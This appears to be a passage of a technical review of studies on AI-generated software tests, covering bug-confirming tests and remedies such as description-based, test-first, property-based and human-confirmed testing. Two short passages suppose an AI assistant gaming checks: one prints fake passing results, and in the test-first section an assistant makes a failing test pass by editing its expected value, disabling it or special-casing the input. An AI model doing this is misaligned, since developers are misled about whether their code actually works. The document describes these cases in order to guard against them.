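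There is better evidence that reviewers are short of time. O'Reilly's essay cites data on 28 million workflows from CircleCI, a company that runs automated builds and tests. Activity rose by 59 percent, but the median team's activity on the main branch (the shared version of the code) fell by 7 percent. The essay attributes this to AI letting teams start more work than they can review and finish. It also reports that Fiona Fung, an engineering director at Anthropic, named verification and code review among her team's new bottlenecks.

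Programmers in Kaufman and Murali's experiment confidently accepted wrong assertions that they had taken the time to read, so a lack of time does not explain their mistake, although it can explain why a developer skips a test.

Another explanation is that teams keep including tests after losing sight of what the tests are for. Banik and colleagues quote developers who call this "test theater", and their data offer some support. Strong checks appeared in 24.9 percent of the test changes when testing was the agent's main task, but in only 18.2 percent when the task was to build a feature. An agent that adds tests alongside other work may be producing what a pull request usually contains, with little attention to what the tests establish.

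### Generated tests as ceremony

Mark Seemann, a programmer who writes ploeh blog, makes the most developed version of this argument in a January 2026 essay. He asks what justifies trusting a test when the test is itself code and may contain mistakes. He calls his view an interim conclusion and offers no data on how developers behave.

Seemann argues that a programmer should see the test fail. Someone who writes a test before the feature exists predicts that it will fail, then runs it to check. The failure doesn't prove the test correct, but it shows that the test responds to the missing feature. When a model writes tests for existing code and they all pass on the first run, nobody has predicted a failure and checked for it. Seemann doubts that reading the tests will make up for this, because developers who regard testing as a chore are unlikely to read closely, and even a careful reader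 can miss an assertion that is true whatever the code does.

Seemann gives the example of a model that writes machine code its user can't read. If the user asks the same model for tests, it could supply a program that prints passing results without running the system, and the user couldn't tell it from a real test. He argues that people who never inspect generated code are in much the same position, and that without human engagement their tests are "mere ceremony".

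The argument is strongest against tests that can't fail, such as those without assertions, and weaker against bug-confirming tests, which can fail. If a programmer who has forgotten the century rule writes a test expecting `True` for 1900 before writing the function, the test fails at first because there is no function to run. It passes once the programmer writes the faulty code. The initial failure shows that the test depends on the function, but not that `True` is the right answer. The same is true when a programmer breaks finished code to see a test fail.

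Seemann also undervalues unread tests, which can still serve as regression tests, like those that Meta's tool generates. He would accept a process in which a model writes each test before the code, and a person reviews the test, watches it fail and makes sure the model doesn't change it while writing the code. The review is the step that could catch a wrong expected value, if the reviewer knows what the code is supposed to do.

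## Trials of remedies: getting the expected result from somewhere else

To avoid bug-confirming tests, a developer or a tool needs an expected result that does not come from the faulty code. Researchers have tried taking it from a written description, a general rule, a second model, an earlier version of the program, or a person. Few of these trials used the same programs or measures, so their figures can seldom be compared directly.

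### Replacing the code with a description

Zhao and colleagues had models read each of their 318 buggy Java methods and describe what the method was meant to do. In the prompt, they warned the model that the code might be wrong and asked it not to quote the code. The model then wrote tests from the description without the method's code, though it still had the method's name and inputs and other parts of the class.

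The researchers compared this with three other prompts. The average results per configuration were:

| What the model saw | Bug-confirming tests | Bug-revealing tests | Methods with a bug-confirming test | Methods with a bug-revealing test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Code only** | 138 (3.84%) | 104 (2.98%) | 62 | 45 |
| **Description only** | 113 (2.69%) | 187 (4.50%) | 48 | 73 |
| **Description and code** | 146 (3.80%) | 122 (3.17%) | 61 | 52 |
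| **Neither** | 64 (1.62%) | 95 (2.52%) | 29 | 55 |

Models revealed bugs in about 60 percent more methods when given only the description than when given only the code. Adding the description to the code barely helped. This may explain why summarizing the code first did not help in Konstantinou and colleagues' experiments, where the code apparently stayed in the prompt.

Most of the protection came from hiding the code. Among tests that distinguished the buggy version from the repaired one, 57 percent confirmed the bug when the models saw only the code, 38 percent when they saw only the description, and 40 percent when they saw neither. The description mainly helped the models write more tests that worked. About 81 percent of the tests written from descriptions passed on at least one version of the code, compared with 57 percent of those written with neither.

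Some of the bug-confirming tests written with neither probably reflect a misunderstanding that the model shared with the original programmer. Others may reflect the rest of the class, which was still visible and could contain the same mistake or code that relied on the faulty behavior. Still others may be coincidences. If a method returns only true or false, as `StringUtils.equals` does, any wrong guess on an input that triggers the bug will match the faulty result. The 1.62 percent is therefore best read as an upper limit on the share of tests that asserted a shared misreading in this setting.

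### Descriptions that keep the bug

A description written from faulty code can pass the fault on to the tests. One buggy method prepared the text of a tooltip, the small label that appears when someone points at part of a web page. The method should have *escaped* the text, converting characters that have a special meaning in web pages, but it inserted the text unchanged. The model wrote in its description that the text "should be properly escaped", which left the escaping to the code that called the method. Three of the resulting tests confirmed the bug and none revealed it.

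Zhao and colleagues then tried a longer prompt, in which they told the model to look for logical mistakes and missing safeguards and then describe a corrected version of the method. In its new description of the tooltip method, the model said the method must escape the text. Five tests revealed the bug and none confirmed it. The model also added a rule for missing text, but the repaired method has no such rule.

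Across all the methods, the longer prompt reduced bug-confirming tests to 1.91 percent and raised bug-revealing tests to 4.98 percent. Tests that failed on both versions rose from 16.2 to 18.2 percent, probably because the models sometimes invented requirements. When the model did the same analysis but wrote its tests with the code still in view, 3.85 percent of them confirmed the bug and 3.06 percent revealed it, almost the same rates as with the code alone.

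Two people read all 636 descriptions that two of the models wrote with the longer prompt:

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| **Described the correct behavior** | 198 (62%) | 151 (47%) |
| **Kept the bug** | 48 (15%) | 66 (21%) |
| **Did neither** | 72 (23%) | 101 (32%) |

Half of the 48 Gemini descriptions that kept the bug led to a bug-confirming test, compared with 7 percent of the others. But only 80 of Gemini's 198 correct descriptions led to a bug-revealing test, presumably because the tests from the rest never used an input that triggered the fault.

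A developer usually doesn't know whether the code contains a bug, so the method also has to work on correct code. On correct code, tests written from descriptions failed slightly more often than tests written from the code (39.0 versus 37.5 percent) and covered slightly more lines (75.1 versus 71.5 percent). With either method, more than a third of the tests failed, so many teams would still be tempted to keep only the tests that pass.

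Revising the tests did less harm when the model worked from a description. After three rounds of revising tests that failed to run, the average configuration had gained 36 bug-revealing tests and 18 bug-confirming ones. When the prompt included the code, those numbers were almost exactly reversed.

### Writing the tests first

A developer who still has the original request can use it instead of a description derived from the code. In the experiments on model-written programs, writing tests from the original request in a new session raised detection from about 14 percent to about 25 percent. The new session must not have access to the code, because a coding agent that can open the project's files may read the function before testing it.

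In *test-driven development*, a programmer writes each test before the code it checks. In an essay on ploeh blog, Mark Seemann says he would accept a version of this with an AI assistant in which the developer reviews each test and sees it fail first. To guard against later changes to the test, he suggests that the developer stage it, which saves its exact text in the version control system, before the assistant writes the code. Afterwards, the developer checks that the test is unchanged, reviews the new code and commits both.

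An assistant can make a failing leap-year test pass by changing the expected result from `False` to `True`. Comparing the test with the saved copy would expose this, but the developer should also look for changes elsewhere. The assistant might have disabled the test, altered the data it uses, or written a function that returns `False` for 1900 but doesn't handle other century years.

Seemann warns that the process loses its value if the assistant switches between failing and passing tests too quickly for anyone to follow. He also suggests that people write the tests and let models write the code. The expected results would then come from a person, but Seemann thinks this is probably unrealistic because most programmers dislike writing tests.

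Writing tests first doesn't prevent a shared misreading and could make its effects worse. Suppose the assistant wrongly believes that an account should stay open on day 30 and writes a test for that behavior. It then has to write faulty code to pass the test, and would have to reject a correct function. Konstantinou and colleagues did not measure this risk, because the tests in their experiment were not used in writing the code.

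### Testing general properties

A *property-based test* checks a general rule on many automatically generated inputs, so nobody has to work out the right answer for each one. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, illustrate this with a function that sorts a list of numbers. A similar test, using the Python library Hypothesis, could look like this:

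```
@given(lists(integers()))
def test_sort(numbers):
    result = sort(numbers)
    assert all(a <= b for a, b in zip(result, result[1:]))
```

The first line makes Hypothesis generate lists of whole numbers, 100 lists by default. The assertion checks that no number in the result is larger than the one after it. If the assertion fails for some list, Hypothesis searches for a simpler list that also makes it fail, so that the mistake is easier to understand.

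This property is correct but incomplete. A function that turns `[3, 1, 2]` into `[1, 3]` passes, although it has lost a number. A function that always returns an empty list passes too. A second property is necessary, which requires the result to contain exactly the same numbers as the input:

```
    assert Counter(result) == Counter(numbers)
```

Here `Counter` counts how often each number occurs. Together, the two properties describe sorting completely.

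A property doesn't record the output for any particular input, so a model can't copy one wrong answer into it, but the model can still copy a wrong rule. For example, the faulty leap-year function always satisfies the property "every year divisible by 4 is a leap year".

*PGS* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used properties to find and repair mistakes in generated programs. In its system, a language model has two roles, writing the program and testing it. As tester, the model derives five properties from the problem description and turns them into checks. The system discards any check that contradicts the examples supplied with the problem, then runs the program on model-generated inputs and looks for violations. If it finds several, it reports the one with the shortest input. The model then revises the program, and the process can repeat for up to five rounds.

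The researchers argue that this works because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. On 100 programming problems, the model DeepSeek-R1-32B wrote a correct program 63 percent of the time, but its checks were correct 87 percent of the time. Discarding the checks that contradicted the examples raised the share of correct checks to 93 percent. The gap was widest on the hardest problems, where 32 percent of the programs and 76 percent of the checks were correct.

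An accurate check may still miss mistakes, as the sorting example shows. On a larger set of problems, 25.3 percent of the model's programs ran normally but gave wrong answers. Adding the checks caught about half of these, leaving 12.6 percent of all programs wrong but undetected. The checks did not reject correct programs, since the share that passed stayed at 64.4 percent. Among programs that finished without an error, the correct share rose from about 72 to 84 percent.

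These results depend partly on the examples that came with the problems. Someone who knew the right answers had supplied the examples, so the system could use them as an independent check to reject bad properties. A developer's request to an assistant often contains no examples. Li, Liu and colleagues also warn in *Beyond Superficial Tests* that models tend to write weak properties, which provide "a false sense of security".

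In *Can LLMs Test Their Own Code?*, Holloway, Wang and colleagues found that generated properties can catch mistakes that ordinary tests miss. Between 2.8 and 15.3 percent of the model-written programs that passed their unit tests failed a property-based test. The researchers examined the failures by hand and found that 26 percent exposed real bugs in the collections' reference solutions. Studies that treat those solutions as correct may therefore misclassify some tests.

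### Property tests on real software

The programs in those collections are short, and their descriptions are precise. Naziri and colleagues instead studied ten large programs, including databases, compilers and remote login tools. They compared Proptest-AI, which gives a model the documentation, with Agentic-PBT, in which a coding agent reads the source code and documentation, writes property-based tests and runs them.

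Unlike a pass-only filter, Agentic-PBT has an agent judge whether each test failure is a bug or a false alarm. The agent reports the failures it judges to be bugs and revises the tests that raised false alarms. It is instructed to test only behavior explicitly claimed for the code.

One of its tests found a bug in cronie, which runs jobs at scheduled times. According to the manual, the entry `*/2` in the day-of-the-week field means every second day, starting on Sunday. Although the agent could read cronie's code, it wrote a 92-line program that worked out the correct times from the manual and compared them with cronie's output. For one schedule that should have skipped Monday, cronie listed a job at midnight on Monday. In a sample of 500 of the agent's tests, an estimated 78 percent checked a property stated in the documentation.

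Most failures were still false alarms. The researchers examined 30 from each tool and judged nine of Agentic-PBT's and four of Proptest-AI's to be real bugs. With a sample this small, the true share of Agentic-PBT's failures that are real bugs could be anywhere from about 17 to 48 percent. In an earlier evaluation of Agentic-PBT on Python libraries, researchers judged 28 of 50 reports to be real, but those 50 came from the 80 percent of reports that a language model had ranked highest.

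The real bugs were useful to the software's maintainers. Naziri and colleagues filed 180 reports, 44 of which duplicated bugs others had already reported. Of the other 136, maintainers had confirmed 65 and rejected three, and the rest were awaiting a response.

### Using a different model

Developers might hope that a second model would notice mistakes that the first one missed. He and colleagues tested this by keeping DeepSeek-R1-32B as the programmer and changing the model that wrote the checks. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in four collections:

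| Model that wrote the checks | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 93.3 | 73.8 | 64.4 | 38.1 |
| **DeepSeek-R1-32B (same model)** | 97.6 | 87.2 | 76.5 | 49.7 |
| **Qwen2.5** | 96.8 | 86.6 | 74.9 | 48.4 |
| **Qwen3-30B** | 97.2 | 87.2 | 76.1 | 49.6 |

A different model never did better than the same one. However, both alternatives were weaker at programming than DeepSeek-R1-32B, so their lower ability could have offset any benefit from their independence. A fairer comparison would use an equally capable model from another company.

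Qwen2.5 solved only 31.8 percent of the LiveCodeBench problems on its own, yet its checks helped the stronger model improve from 64.4 to 74.9 percent. This supports the argument that a model can check some programs it could not have written.

Holloway and colleagues also rotated the models that wrote the properties, and concluded that the failure rates they found did not result from models treating their own programs differently. But both studies used properties, and neither counted unit tests that confirm bugs. A second model might make more difference when each test needs a specific expected value, because the model writing the test then has to solve the problem for that input.

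Even then, the benefit will probably be modest. Models from different companies share many more mistakes than chance would explain. A second model can also copy the faulty result if it sees the code, and the evidence from the four prompts suggests that it can do so even if it sees only a description. Giving an agent the role of "tester" does not make it independent if the information it receives already contains the fault.

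### Reporting failing tests

A tool can keep failing tests and ask someone whether the failures reveal a bug. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for tests that pass on the existing code but fail after a proposed change. The existing code supplies the expected result, and a failure shows that the change has altered the program's behavior. The programmer then has to say whether the new behavior was intended.

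The more successful of the system's two methods works as follows:

1. A language model reads the proposed change, its title and its summary, and infers what the programmer wanted to achieve.
2. The model lists mistakes that somebody could make while doing this.
3. For each mistake, it creates a faulty version of the existing code.
4. It writes tests that pass on the existing code and fail on the faulty version.
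5. The system runs these tests on the proposed change and keeps those that fail.

The other method skips the first three steps and treats the proposed change itself as the faulty version. Becker and colleagues compared both with TestGen-LLM, Meta's earlier generator of regression tests, which knew nothing about the change:

| Method | Tests generated | Tests that failed only after the change | Changes with at least one such test |
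|---|---|---|---|
| **Inferring the purpose and likely mistakes** | 811 | 52 (6.4%) | 49 of 617 (7.9%) |
| **Treating the change as faulty** | 1,621 | 41 (2.5%) | 26 of 654 (4.0%) |
| **TestGen-LLM** | 4,499 | 89 (2.0%) | 43 of 1,185 (3.6%) |

Nearly all of these failures were false alarms. Some occurred because the programmer had meant to change the behavior. Others came from badly written tests, such as tests that checked that the code called a function a certain number of times or that used a faulty stand-in for another part of the system.

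Meta used language models and fixed rules to score test failures so that people had fewer to review. One rule raised the score when a result switched between true and false after a code change that seemed unrelated to it. Another raised it when behavior differed after a change that was only supposed to reorganize the code. Discarding the lowest-scoring failures cut the review work by about 70 percent. Becker and colleagues believe that this lost no real bugs, but they did not check every discarded failure.

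Between mid-September and the end of October 2025, the team contacted 41 engineers about the most promising failures. Eight confirmed a bug, and the team judged that four of these bugs would have caused serious failures. Even after filtering, about four in five messages were false alarms.

Engineers could dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes at most without reading the test, because they were given a description of the change in behavior and asked whether they expected it. Even at five minutes each, the 33 false alarms would have taken less than three hours in total, or about 20 minutes for every bug found. This estimate leaves out the computing cost and the time Meta's own reviewers spent on failures they never sent to engineers, and it applies only to changes that Meta had already flagged as risky.

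Like regression testing, the method can't reveal bugs already in the code or check new functions, which developers often ask assistants to write. It may also report the fix for an old bug as a possible mistake.

### Breaking the code on purpose

Seemann also suggests a check for tests written after the code. The developer temporarily breaks the code, confirms that the test fails and then restores the code. This exposes tests that can't fail, such as those that have no assertions or never run the code they are meant to test.

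It shows that a test is sensitive to the code, but not that its expected value is right. Suppose a developer has the faulty leap-year function, which returns `True` for 1900, and breaks it by reversing all its answers:

| Test of the year 1900 | Faulty function | Function with its answers reversed |
|---|---|---|
| **Expects `True` (wrong)** | Passes | Fails |
| **Expects `False` (right)** | Fails | Passes |

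The developer is looking for a test that passes normally and fails when the code is broken. Only the wrong test does this.

Tools can automate this process by injecting many small faults and selecting the tests that catch them, but in the study by Hamidi and colleagues, tests selected this way detected very few of the hard faults. Earlier research showed that tests that catch injected faults also tend to catch human programmers' mistakes. Hamidi and colleagues suggest that this relationship doesn't hold for models' mistakes, so catching injected faults may be weaker evidence that a test will find bugs in generated code.

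### Asking a person to confirm the result

When a request is ambiguous, the person who made it may be the only reliable source of the expected result. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) describes TiCoder, a tool that uses tests to find out what a person wants. A language model suggests several versions of a function and several tests. In one form of the test prompt, the function contains only `pass`, a Python placeholder that does nothing, so the model has no code to copy a result from. TiCoder then shows the tests to the user, who can see which ones match the request.

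For the function that closes inactive accounts, a test could check whether an account is open or closed on day 30. The person who wrote the request can say which is correct without reading any code. If the answer is "closed", a tool can reject every suggested function that keeps the account open. The original wording allows both readings, so a second model or a new session could not settle the question with the same authority.

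The person can answer only the questions that the tool presents. If the model's tests cover day 5 and day 90, nobody will notice the disagreement about day 30. A tool could look for inputs on which the suggested functions give different results and present those first. This would work well when the suggestions vary, but would find nothing if they all contained the same misreading.

People can also approve a wrong answer, as they often did in Kaufman and Murali's experiment, although a question about one account on one day should be easier to judge than the assertions there. If a tool displays a suggested answer, people may accept it too readily, just as EvoSuite's users tended to stay close to the tests they started with. Showing only the input and asking for the result would avoid this but take more effort.

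The effort of answering questions limits how many a tool can reasonably ask a developer. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), a later paper on TiCoder, therefore examines developers' time, mental effort and accuracy in judging generated code. Questions about boundaries, such as day 30 or the year 1900, are probably the best use of developers' time, because plausible interpretations of a request often differ there.
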